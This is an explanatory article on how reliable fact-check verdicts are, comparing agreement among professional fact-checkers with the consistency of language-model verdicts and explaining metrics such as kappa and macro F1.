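# The reliability of AI fact-check verdicts and how models weigh sources

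## What is a fact-check verdict, and how is its reliability measured?

Fact-checking is the practice of testing public statements against evidence and publishing the result. Specialist news organisations such as PolitiFact do much of it. Many give each claim they check a verdict, a label such as "false" or "half true" that records the checker's conclusion. A graded verdict is a label from a scale with steps between true and false.

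People now ask language models for the same labels. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) say in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* that millions of users already rely on chatbots for verification. A reliability figure for these verdicts means little unless the reader knows what the label rates and which statistic was used.

### The steps of a check

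A Nigerian presidential candidate once said, "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women." The sentence is a training example in *AVeriTeC* (2023), by Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, a dataset of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Nobody can check it as it stands, because "we" could mean any country. The first step is to restate it as "Nigeria has 21 million unemployed young men and women", with the speaker and date attached. The date matters because unemployment changes from year to year. Restating can also mean splitting a sentence into separate claims, so one about productivity in Scotland and in Wales becomes two claims, each with its own verdict.

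The checker then gathers evidence. The annotators who built AVeriTeC broke each claim into questions and answered them from web pages. For the Nigerian claim, obvious questions would be how many young people the national statistics office counted as unemployed just before the speech, and which ages the count covered. Each answer needed a link, and the annotators' search tool aimed to show only pages older than the claim, so that nobody would check a January claim against March data. Professional checkers search more widely. Under PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, reporters contact the speaker, look up earlier fact-checks, search databases and consult experts. They are also told to prefer primary sources, which are the original records, to secondary sources that report on them.

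Then the checker has to weigh the evidence. Suppose the statistics office did publish a figure of 21 million, but for people of all ages. The data alone can't settle whether the candidate is wrong or roughly right about the wrong group, so someone must decide how much the slip matters. At PolitiFact, the reporter proposes a rating and agrees it with an editor, then two more editors join the discussion. They consider whether the statement is literally true, whether it allows another reading, whether the speaker has proved it, and how the site treated similar statements before. The three editors vote, and two votes decide the rating. PolitiFact told the American Press Institute in an interview that the editors sometimes disagree over neighbouring ratings such as "half true" and "mostly true".

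The last step is to explain the label, and AVeriTeC also uses this step to check it. A new annotator who has not seen the original fact-check receives only the claim, its details, and the questions and answers, then picks a label and writes a justification. If this label differs from the previous annotator's, other people collect the evidence again and repeat the check. If the labels still differ, AVeriTeC drops the claim. This makes the reference verdicts (the human verdicts against which researchers score a model) more consistent, but it also removes some claims on which careful people disagreed.

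Researchers usually divide automated fact-checking into claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification, and divide verification into the verdict and its justification (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*). A language model can do any of these steps, and studies differ in how many they give it. The 2025 paper tested Llama 3 models released in 2024. A web search supplied up to ten results per claim, and the model wrote a step-by-step analysis, a verdict and a short explanation. Schlichtkrull and colleagues divided the work among more components. BLOOM, a small language model, wrote the search questions, a separate classifier judged whether each piece of evidence supported or refuted the claim, and a fixed rule turned those judgements into a verdict.

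DeVerna and colleagues tested some models with built-in web search, which found their own evidence, and others that received only the claim and the name of whoever made it. The second group had no evidence step, so their verdicts relied on what they had retained from training. When a model does search, a wrong verdict can come from a poor search as well as from poor judgement. In all of these studies, journalists had already picked the claims worth checking.

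### Three label schemes

PolitiFact's scale has six ratings. *Behind the Meter* (Adair, 2007), by PolitiFact's founding editor, explains that it has so many because truth in politics is "not black and white" and a statement can be half true without being false. The definitions in the table come from *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013).

AVeriTeC has four labels, including one for claims that the evidence cannot settle. A third scheme is for citations, which chatbots that search the web often attach to each sentence of an answer. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had human judges and the model GPT-4o grade whether the cited passage backs the sentence.

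| Scheme and what it grades | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact: the truth of a claim | True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| | Mostly true | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| | Half true | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context |
| | Mostly false | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
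| | False | Not accurate |
| | Pants on fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |
| AVeriTeC: what the evidence shows | Supported | The evidence supports the claim |
| | Refuted | The evidence contradicts the claim |
| | Not enough evidence | Some aspect of the claim remains neither supported nor refuted |
| | Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | Credible evidence points both ways, or the claim is true but misleads by omission |
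| Citation support: what one passage shows | Full support | The passage backs everything in the sentence |
| | Partial support | The passage backs some of the sentence and not the rest |
| | No support | The passage backs no part of the sentence |

The labels on these scales can't be matched one to one, with "half true" equal to "partial support" and "false" equal to "refuted". For example, a sentence may have two entangled halves, and the only source anyone can find may confirm the first without addressing the second. On the citation scale, this is partial support. Under the AVeriTeC guidelines, it is "not enough evidence", because a supported part joined to an undecided part leaves the whole undecided. A PolitiFact panel would look at each part and then rate the accuracy of the statement overall, so its rating would depend on whether the second half is true, or at least on whether the speaker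 could show that it is.

Adair places the burden of proof on the person who makes a statement. According to AVeriTeC's guidelines, many fact-checkers call a claim false when nobody can find evidence for it, but AVeriTeC annotators must label such claims "not enough evidence", whatever the original rating was. One example is the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was the country's first nationwide curfew since independence. The annotator found no earlier curfew, but one might have left no trace online, so the label is "not enough evidence". The exception is for wildly unlikely claims, such as "Shakira is Canadian", which counts as refuted because so much is on record about the singer that a Canadian connection would have surfaced. For claims between these two cases, annotators rely on their own sense of doubt.

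Citation support is narrower still, because it measures only whether the cited passage backs a sentence. One sentence in the citation study contained three claims: that John Mayer was eleven years older than Taylor Swift, that the age gap strained their relationship, and that Swift felt taken advantage of. The cited passage confirmed only the age gap, and both the human judge and GPT-4o chose partial support. The other two claims may still be true. A false sentence can also earn full support if the passage contains the same falsehood, since Thakur and colleagues treat the cited passage as true for the exercise.

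Some fact-checkers think grading claims is a mistake. FactCheck.org, another American organisation, publishes no ratings. Its founder, Brooks Jackson, quoted in Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*, objected that there is "no agreed method for determining the precise degree of mendacity" of statements between true and false. His example was a senator who said that a majority of Americans are conservative. The poll put the figure at 40 per cent, making conservatives the largest group but not a majority. PolitiFact rated the claim "mostly true" and later "half true"; Jackson would have called it false and added that the senator had a point. They had the same poll but disagreed about how much credit to give a claim that was nearly right, so more evidence would not have helped.

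Researchers also change the labels they test models on. Sahitaj and colleagues merged "pants on fire" into "false", on the reasonable ground that ridiculousness is not a degree of truth, and then tested models on five, three and two labels. The two-label version counts "half true" as "mostly true", so a model that accepts a half-true claim as true is correct, though the same answer would be an error on the five-label scale. DeVerna and colleagues added a "Not Enough Information" label to PolitiFact's six so that models could abstain.

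### Consistency, agreement and accuracy

Consistency is how often a checker gives the same claim the same verdict when asked again. Agreement is how often two checkers give the same claim the same verdict. Accuracy is how often a checker's verdict matches the reference verdict, so in practice it is agreement with a party whose answer the researchers treat as correct.

A checker can be perfectly consistent and still be useless. A program that labels every claim "refuted" would be 100 per cent consistent. It would also be 62 per cent accurate on the AVeriTeC test set without reading anything, because 62 per cent of the claims there are refuted. More realistically, a model with a fixed misconception about a topic will repeat the same wrong verdict each time.

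A model that gives consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but inconsistency limits how accurate it can be. If a model changes its verdict on 20 per cent of claims between two runs, at most one of its two verdicts on each of those claims can match the reference, so its average accuracy over the two runs cannot exceed 90 per cent.

Accuracy also depends on the quality of the reference verdict. For Jackson's senator, a model that answered "mostly true" would have matched PolitiFact's first rating but not its second. A matching label also doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked ChatGPT (the 2023 model gpt-3.5-turbo) about a claim on the vitamin content of dandelion greens. It correctly answered "supported" but cited a nonexistent statement by the US Department of Agriculture. Their main score therefore gives credit for a verdict only when the system's evidence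 sufficiently resembles the evidence that human annotators found.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement: the number of claims on which two checkers chose the same label, divided by the number of claims. Its weakness is that checkers who lean heavily on one label will often coincide without trying. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula as

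$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement one would expect by chance. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the checkers achieved, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Negative values mean that the checkers agreed less often than chance would predict.

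Suppose two checkers each label 100 claims, each calls 80 of them false and 20 true, and they agree on 80 claims. Only one set of counts fits that description:

| | Second checker: false | Second checker: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checker: false | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First checker: true | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

*Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates chance agreement by multiplying the two checkers' shares for each label and adding up the products. By chance, both would say "false" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the claims and "true" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. The checkers' 80 per cent agreement is therefore only three eighths of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. The table shows that they disagreed on many of the "true" verdicts, as the second checker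 agreed with only 10 of the first checker's 20.

If each checker had split the claims evenly between the two labels and they had still agreed on 80 of the 100, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.6. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of labels as well as on how often the checkers agree, so kappas from datasets with different mixes are hard to compare.

Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined. Cohen's kappa assumes that each checker keeps their own mix of labels but assigns them without looking at the claims. Free-marginal kappa assumes that every label is equally likely, which raises the result for the two checkers in the table from 0.375 to 0.6. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second set of annotators redo 100 AVeriTeC claims, the free-marginal kappa was 0.619. Fleiss' kappa, which estimates chance from the labels actually used, was 0.503 for the same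 verdicts.

Fleiss' kappa is the usual choice for more than two checkers. It counts the pairs of checkers who agree. If two of three checkers say "false" and the third says "true", one of the three pairs agrees on that claim.

None of these versions takes account of how far apart two verdicts are. A split between "true" and "mostly true" counts as a full disagreement, exactly like a split between "true" and "pants on fire". Weighted kappa repairs this by giving each disagreement a penalty that grows with distance:

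$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of claims to which the first checker gave label $i$ and the second gave label $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty, which is zero when the labels match. With linear weights, the penalty is the number of steps between the labels, so on PolitiFact's scale it runs from 1 for adjacent labels to 5 for labels at opposite ends. Quadratic weights square the number of steps, so the penalty runs from 1 to 25.

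This is usually the fairer measure for graded verdicts, but it requires ordered labels with roughly even steps between them. PolitiFact's ratings more or less meet that requirement, apart from the odd last step from "false" to "pants on fire". AVeriTeC's labels do not, because "not enough evidence" is not halfway between supported and refuted.

### Macro F1

Studies that compare a model's verdicts with reference verdicts often report macro F1 instead of accuracy. Macro F1 is calculated from the precision (P) and recall (R) for each label. For the label "false", precision is the share of claims the model labeled "false" that are also labeled "false" in the reference. Recall is the share of claims labeled "false" in the reference that the model also labeled "false". A label's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the unweighted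 average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a label with 60 claims counts as much as one with 600.

The program that always answers "refuted" shows the difference. On the AVeriTeC test set its precision for "refuted" is 0.62 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.77. For the other three labels it scores zero. The average is 0.19, a much better description of the program than an accuracy of 62 per cent. (Its kappa against the reference verdicts is exactly 0.)

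Macro F1 does not quite treat all labels equally, because precision depends on how common each label is (*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, 2024). Suppose a model recognises half of the "conflicting evidence" claims and wrongly gives that label to 5 per cent of the refuted claims. The AVeriTeC test set has 620 refuted claims and 63 conflicting ones, so the model would apply the label wrongly about as often as correctly, and F1 for the label would be about 0.50. If the test set had equal numbers of refuted and conflicting claims, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.65.

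The term "macro F1" is also ambiguous, because some researchers average the F1 scores of the labels, while others average precision and recall over the labels and then take the harmonic mean. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the two calculations can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same verdicts. Abstentions also need separate treatment. DeVerna and colleagues left "Not Enough Information" out of the labels they averaged because PolitiFact has no equivalent rating, and they analysed separately how often each model used it.

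## How often do professional fact-checkers agree?

Accuracy and macro F1 treat the reference verdict as correct. That verdict usually comes from a single organisation, so it matters how often a second one would have chosen the same label. In the four studies that allow a count, two professional fact-checkers gave matching verdicts about two-thirds of the time. Some of the mismatches come from how researchers compared the verdicts. Agreement is much higher when researchers ask only whether both checkers found something wrong with the claim.

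### Agreement on the exact label

In *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), the political scientist Chloe Lim compared 1,178 checks by PolitiFact with 325 by the Fact Checker, a Washington Post column. All were of statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. The Post rates statements from one Pinocchio, for a "shading of the facts", to four, for "whoppers", and gives true statements a Geppetto Checkmark. Two people read the articles' titles to decide which dealt with the same statement, and found 77 matches. Lim puts the overlap at one statement in ten, though 77 is about a quarter of the Post's checks.

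*FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025), which reviews studies of agreement between fact-checkers, reports that the outlets agreed on 49 of the 77 claims, or 64 per cent. They agreed fairly often on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on claims in the range of "half true" and "mostly false". Lim's 2017 draft gave a kappa of 0.52, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017).

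Brazilian fact-checkers have a similar record. Lelo (2023), in *Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates*, examined five organisations' verdicts from the 2022 presidential campaign. Altuncu and colleagues report that 142 of the 600 checks overlapped and that the verdicts agreed in 97 of those, or 68 per cent. Lelo attributes the disagreements to conflicting methods and different interpretations of the candidates' words.

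The largest comparison, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), used software to match claims from 11,639 articles by Snopes, a site best known for investigating rumours, with claims from 10,710 articles by PolitiFact. The articles were published between January 2016 and August 2022. The software scored pairs of claims by the words they shared, giving rarer words more weight, and accepted pairs above a set score. It found a PolitiFact match for 749 Snopes claims. The ratings were identical in 521 of those pairs (69.6 per cent).

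All three studies depend on claims that two organisations happened to choose. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, avoided this by having three professional fact-checkers research the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's software had flagged for checking. The checkers labelled each article "true", "misleading", "false" or "can't tell". All three chose the same label for 49.3 per cent of the articles, two agreed on another 42.0 per cent, and all three differed on 8.7 per cent. An average pair of checkers therefore agreed on 63 per cent of the articles, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.38. The checkers also scored each article's accuracy on a numerical scale, and their scores correlated less well with one another for political articles (0.56) than for the rest (0.69).

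The four percentages are surprisingly close, given that the scales and the mix of claims differ. Still, the study that left no room for selection produced the lowest figure, so badly matched claims alone are unlikely to explain the disagreement.

### Agreement that something is wrong

Michelle Amazeen, a communication scholar, found that fact-checkers almost always agreed about claims in television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 US presidential campaigns. She studied claims that at least two of PolitiFact, the Washington Post and FactCheck.org had checked. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* lists 53 such claims for 2008 and 97 for 2012. Agreement ranged from 95 to 100 per cent, depending on the year and on which outlets had checked the claim.

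Amazeen treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same verdict, so her figures don't show whether the outlets would agree on a graded verdict. FactCheck.org has no rating scale, and Amazeen told Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, that her earlier work had shown little correspondence between the Washington Post's scale and PolitiFact's. She said that one Pinocchio from the Post did not consistently mean "mostly true" on PolitiFact's scale.

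Agreement rates also need to be compared with chance, because fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that look doubtful. Only 8 per cent of the verdicts from the 39 organisations in the FACTors dataset are "true", according to *Fact-check?* (2026). Two checkers who each called a random 92 per cent of claims inaccurate would agree 85 per cent of the time. With that mix of verdicts, 98 per cent agreement would still give a respectable kappa, which corrects for chance, of about 0.86, but the result would depend heavily on the few claims that either checker found accurate.

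Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, measured both kinds of agreement, using statements that Donald Trump made during his first term. They searched the Washington Post's database of 30,573 false or misleading Trump statements for 513 that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse. A match needed a shared phrase, the same topic and dates no more than three days apart, with some latitude where transcripts differed. They found matches for 77.4 per cent of the 513.

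The outlets agreed moderately on the degree of falsehood, with a correlation of 0.45 between their ratings across the 109 statements that also had a Pinocchio rating. The correlation might have been higher with a full range of statements, since the Post supplied only those with two to four Pinocchios. "Pants on fire" statements almost always got the Post's harshest rating, but "half true" statements were spread almost randomly across the Pinocchio ratings. Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection got four Pinocchios from the Post and "half true" from PolitiFact. He had once received a personal award for donating land in New York State.

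Markowitz and colleagues also conclude that the outlets agreed almost completely on whether a statement was false. The evidence for this is weaker, because the Post's database contained no statements that the Post considered true. As a partial test, the researchers searched the database for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "true" or "mostly true", and found one. More should have turned up if the Post had objected to many of them, but the search accepted only verbatim matches and could have missed some. In a separate sample of 100 statements that PolitiFact had checked, Snopes had checked 8 and FactCheck.org 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether any was true or false.

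### Why the figures differ

Part of the explanation is what researchers count as the same claim. *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) compared what PolitiFact, the Post and FactCheck.org had published on three disputed subjects (whether climate change is real, how much racism matters and what harm the national debt does) rather than matching individual statements. It found substantial differences in both the questions the outlets asked and the answers they gave. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the outlets agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, while only PolitiFact had assessed racism. Having only one outlet's view on racism is a limitation for readers, but it does not show that two checkers gave the same claim different verdicts.

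How researchers translate one rating scale into another also affects the measured level of agreement. In the 2017 draft, Lim reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings", and headlines followed saying that fact-checkers couldn't agree on the truth. Poynter checked the tables and found no claim that one outlet had rated entirely true and the other entirely false. The opposites appeared because Lim split each scale in two, counting "half true" and two Pinocchios as accurate, and "mostly false" and three Pinocchios as inaccurate. Three of the 14 supposed opposites paired "half true" with three Pinocchios, and four paired "mostly false" with two.

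Amazeen also reduced the ratings to two categories, but she separated "true" from everything below it. This removed the differences between degrees of falsehood, whereas Lim's dividing line turned some of the smallest ones into contradictions. It is also unclear whether the rating scales match. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, told Poynter that two Pinocchios could correspond to either "half true" or "mostly false". If she is right, a one-to-one conversion will record disagreements where there are none.

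Even people using the same scale on the same claim can apply it more or less strictly. For *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting published in October, experts judged claims as simply true or false. Their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The experts wrote down their reasons, and most of their disagreement was about how strict to be, not about the facts. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts can read the same government statements and disagree about whether they amount to "most states".

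One strict or lenient person can lower a whole group's agreement score. The three English-language annotators for *TRILOGUE* (2026), a collection of spoken dialogues, had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.317. Two of them agreed 91.6 per cent of the time, while the third used "false" less often. The annotators were not professional fact-checkers, but the same could happen in a small professional panel such as the one Allen and colleagues recruited.

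*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates lasting differences between people from variation in one person's judgements, for example when they are tired. Comparisons of published verdicts mix the two, because an organisation normally checks a claim only once. PolitiFact might have rated the same claim differently a month later, and this kind of inconsistency may account for some of its disagreement with the Post.

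### One conflict in 749?

Lee and colleagues manually examined the 228 pairs of fact-checks with different ratings, sorted them by cause, and concluded that only one was a genuine conflict.

| Cause | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has a more detailed scale | 98 | Snopes uses labels such as "miscaptioned", "scam" and "satire" |
| The sites focused on different things | 59 | Members of Congress gave themselves a 21 per cent pay raise: "false" at Snopes, "mostly false" at PolitiFact |
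| The key fact differed | 57 | Snopes checked whether five people died in the Capitol riot, PolitiFact whether only one did |
| The sites checked at different times | 13 | The rapper DMX had a Covid-19 vaccine days before his heart attack: "unproven" at Snopes, "false" at PolitiFact three days later |
| Contradiction | 1 | Ben Carson said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship: "mostly true" at Snopes, "mostly false" at PolitiFact |

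The 57 pairs with different key facts don't belong in the comparison, but the researchers re-examined only the 228 pairs whose ratings differed. The 521 agreeing pairs must also include false matches, since two different claims about the same event can easily both be false. When the researchers tested their program against Lim's hand-matched claims, a quarter of the matches it proposed were wrong. The 57 pairs are also exactly a quarter of the 228. If the agreeing pairs contain the same share of false matches, removing them from both groups leaves agreement unchanged at 69.6 per cent.

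Setting aside the 13 timing cases is reasonable, because new evidence can justify a new verdict. In the DMX example, however, PolitiFact's article cited the one on Snopes, so the second verdict was not independent of the first. PolitiFact's reporters routinely look up earlier fact-checks, which probably raises agreement in every study of published verdicts.

Most of the 98 differences in rating scale also look harmless. If Snopes calls a photograph "miscaptioned" and PolitiFact calls the claim about it "false", they may still agree on all the facts.

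The 59 differences in focus, by contrast, can be disagreements about how wrong a claim is, which graded verdicts are supposed to record. For example, both sites knew that congressional salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact softened its rating because a 2022 spending bill had increased lawmakers' office budgets, while Snopes did not soften its rating. Some of the 59 pairs must also have been further apart than "false" and "mostly false". After the researchers merged those two labels, and likewise "true" and "mostly true", 193 pairs still differed. The other four causes account for only 169 pairs, so at least 24 of the 193 were differences in focus.

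If we count the 59 and the one contradiction as real disagreements and exclude the other 168, the sites agreed on 521 of 581 pairs, or 90 per cent. Allowing for false matches among the agreeing pairs lowers this to about 87 per cent. Snopes and PolitiFact do agree often, partly because most of the claims they check are false. But Lee and colleagues removed much real disagreement along with the noise.

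### Does every claim have one correct verdict?

Snopes and PolitiFact contradicted each other on Carson because they interpreted one word differently. In a 2014 column, Carson had written that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Both sites had the column, but Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants, while PolitiFact argued that it could include any American.

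The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argue in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013) that fact-checking routinely hides choices of this kind. They object that fact-checkers give one rating to statements containing several facts, and call predictions accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They argue that both practices assume that facts are unambiguous and leave politicians nothing to debate. If a fact-checker rates a statement containing five claims "half true", readers may think that each claim is half true, when some are true and others false. Splitting the statement does not always solve the problem, because a claim may need the others for context. The choice of context is itself political, so on this view no neutral rule can determine which claims to rate together.

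Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the critics had committed the selective sampling they complained of, because they took examples from outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently. She also argued that agreement among fact-checkers was a sign of their accuracy. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that shared political bias would explain the agreement just as well. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about the future or the causes of social and economic events.

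Uscinski is right that agreement does not prove accuracy, but his alternative explanation, political bias, is less consistent with evidence that Allen and colleagues later collected. They showed the headlines and opening lines of their 207 articles to ordinary Americans and averaged the ratings of groups balanced between the parties. In groups of 22 or more, these averages correlated with the average professional rating at 0.66 or higher, compared with 0.62 between individual professionals. If political bias were the main source of the professionals' agreement, a balanced group should not match them so well. The comparison slightly favors the crowd, since averages contain less noise than individual ratings. Bias may also still explain some of the agreement, because participants who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the professionals more than others did.

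In *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, Nieminen and Sankari (2021) examined a random sample of 858 PolitiFact checks to estimate how often the other objections apply. In 279 of them, or 33 per cent, PolitiFact had given one rating to a statement containing several claims. In 92, or 11 per cent, it had rated something Nieminen and Sankari considered uncheckable, such as a prediction or a vague assertion. These are large minorities, but plenty of claims do have one factual answer, such as the rumour that HAARP, an American facility for studying the upper atmosphere, caused floods in Spain.

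Nieminen and Sankari accept that fact-checking may involve subjective judgement, but they think it can still be legitimate if checkers justify their judgements and name their sources. They also suggest a remedy for many of the compound statements. Suppose someone compares politicians' average salary with teachers', and both figures are accurate but not comparable. Rating the whole sentence "half true" casts doubt on two correct numbers, so a fact-checker could rate only the comparison.

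### Using human verdicts to score a model

Most fact-checked claims have only one professional verdict. Of the 113,762 distinct claims that Altuncu and colleagues collected, only 2,977 (2.6 per cent) had been checked by more than one organisation. A model's score on such data therefore usually measures how well it predicts one organisation's verdict on each claim.

If two outlets choose the same label for about two thirds of claims, a model that matches PolitiFact on two thirds has not clearly done worse than another outlet would. A higher score wouldn't show that the model is more accurate than professionals, because it could have learned PolitiFact's habits, including how leniently the site rates claims that are nearly right. Human agreement is generally higher for a simple choice between true and false, so disagreement among fact-checkers would explain less of the gap if a model matched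 only two thirds of those verdicts.

Scores also depend on how many disputed claims a test contains. Allen and colleagues measured how often their crowds rated a true article above one that wasn't true. The crowds did so at least 90 per cent of the time on the 102 articles where all three professionals agreed, and 74 to 78 per cent of the time on the other 105. A dataset that leaves out disputed claims, as AVeriTeC does, therefore tends to give any checker a higher score than it would get on the full range of claims.

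Some apparent model errors are errors in the expert verdicts used as the reference. For *NewsBench*, fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60 per cent of them, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Like the review by Lee and colleagues, this one looked only at disagreements, so it could not reveal claims that the judge and the experts both got wrong.

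Combining verdicts from many organisations gives more data but introduces new errors. Altuncu and colleagues converted the most common short verdicts to six standard labels by hand. For the remaining 46,000 or so checks, they used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, which chose the right label 85 per cent of the time in testing. They corrected some of its least confident choices, but many of the rest are probably wrong, so two organisations that agreed can appear to disagree. *VeriTaS* (2026) splits each verdict into separate judgements, including whether the claim is true and whether missing context creates a false impression. The two salaries in Nieminen and Sankari's example could then be rated true, and the misleading comparison recorded separately.

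More evidence or better instructions will not always produce a single reference verdict. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts judged the same five medical claims using the same research abstracts. Their agreement stayed low even after several rounds of improvements to the task, though five claims are too few to estimate a general rate. Several fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) also struggled to explain how they decided on a final verdict, and one called that step "instinct". Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy publish a verdict of a sentence or more instead of a label, which lets them say which part of a claim is wrong.

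A better reference would contain verdicts and reasons from several professionals who had checked each claim independently. Researchers could then score a model separately on the claims where the professionals agreed and the claims where they disagreed. On the disputed claims, they could compare the model's verdicts with each professional's to see whether they differed more than the professionals' verdicts differed from one another.

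## Does a language model give the same verdict twice?

Language models usually give the same verdict when an identical request is repeated, but not always. Changing the instructions can change verdicts much more than repeating the request does.

The newest models still answer inconsistently. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which repeats easy questions in arithmetic, reading and logic. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on just over 92 per cent of the question families. When one correct answer in several attempts was enough, the twelve best models scored at least 99.3 per cent. These questions weren't fact-checks, but the gap shows that a model that can answer a question correctly may still get it wrong on a given attempt.

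Five things can change between one request for a verdict and the next: the model's random choice of words, the wording of the prompt, the order of the evidence, the search results, and which model the product uses.

### Random sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible token, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the formula as

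$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

where $y_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature.

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives "half true" a probability of 0.55 and "mostly false" 0.45. If it is asked twice, the verdicts will match only 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5 per cent of the time. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, they would match 90.5 per cent of the time. In the first example, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the 0.55 to 0.88, so the verdicts match 79 per cent of the time. This makes the verdict look firmer, although the model's underlying scores haven't changed.

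Most models also write some analysis before the verdict, so a random choice early in that analysis, such as which study to discuss first, can change the verdict.

Verdicts vary most when the model has little firm information about a claim. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, judged 500 claims five times each at temperature 1, without evidence. Its certainty was close to the maximum on claims that the researchers classed as known to the model, and varied much more across the rest.

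### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Identical requests to a model often produce different text, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. This happens because the token probabilities vary slightly from one run to the next.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds it to 1,230. Adding another 4 leaves the total at 1,230. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238 and rounds it to 1,240.

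*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traced the changes in the order of calculations to how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects how the chip divides up its sums. A verdict can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

The company sampled 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, at temperature zero, and got 80 different versions. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 answers were identical.

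A rounding difference this small matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent. The two answers differed from that word on.

Yuan and colleagues also ran several small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, the standard deviation was under 2 points. Long reasoning has more places where two possible next words are nearly tied, and choosing a different one can change everything after it. When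 they stored the numbers with 32 bits instead of 16, the variation on these problems nearly disappeared.

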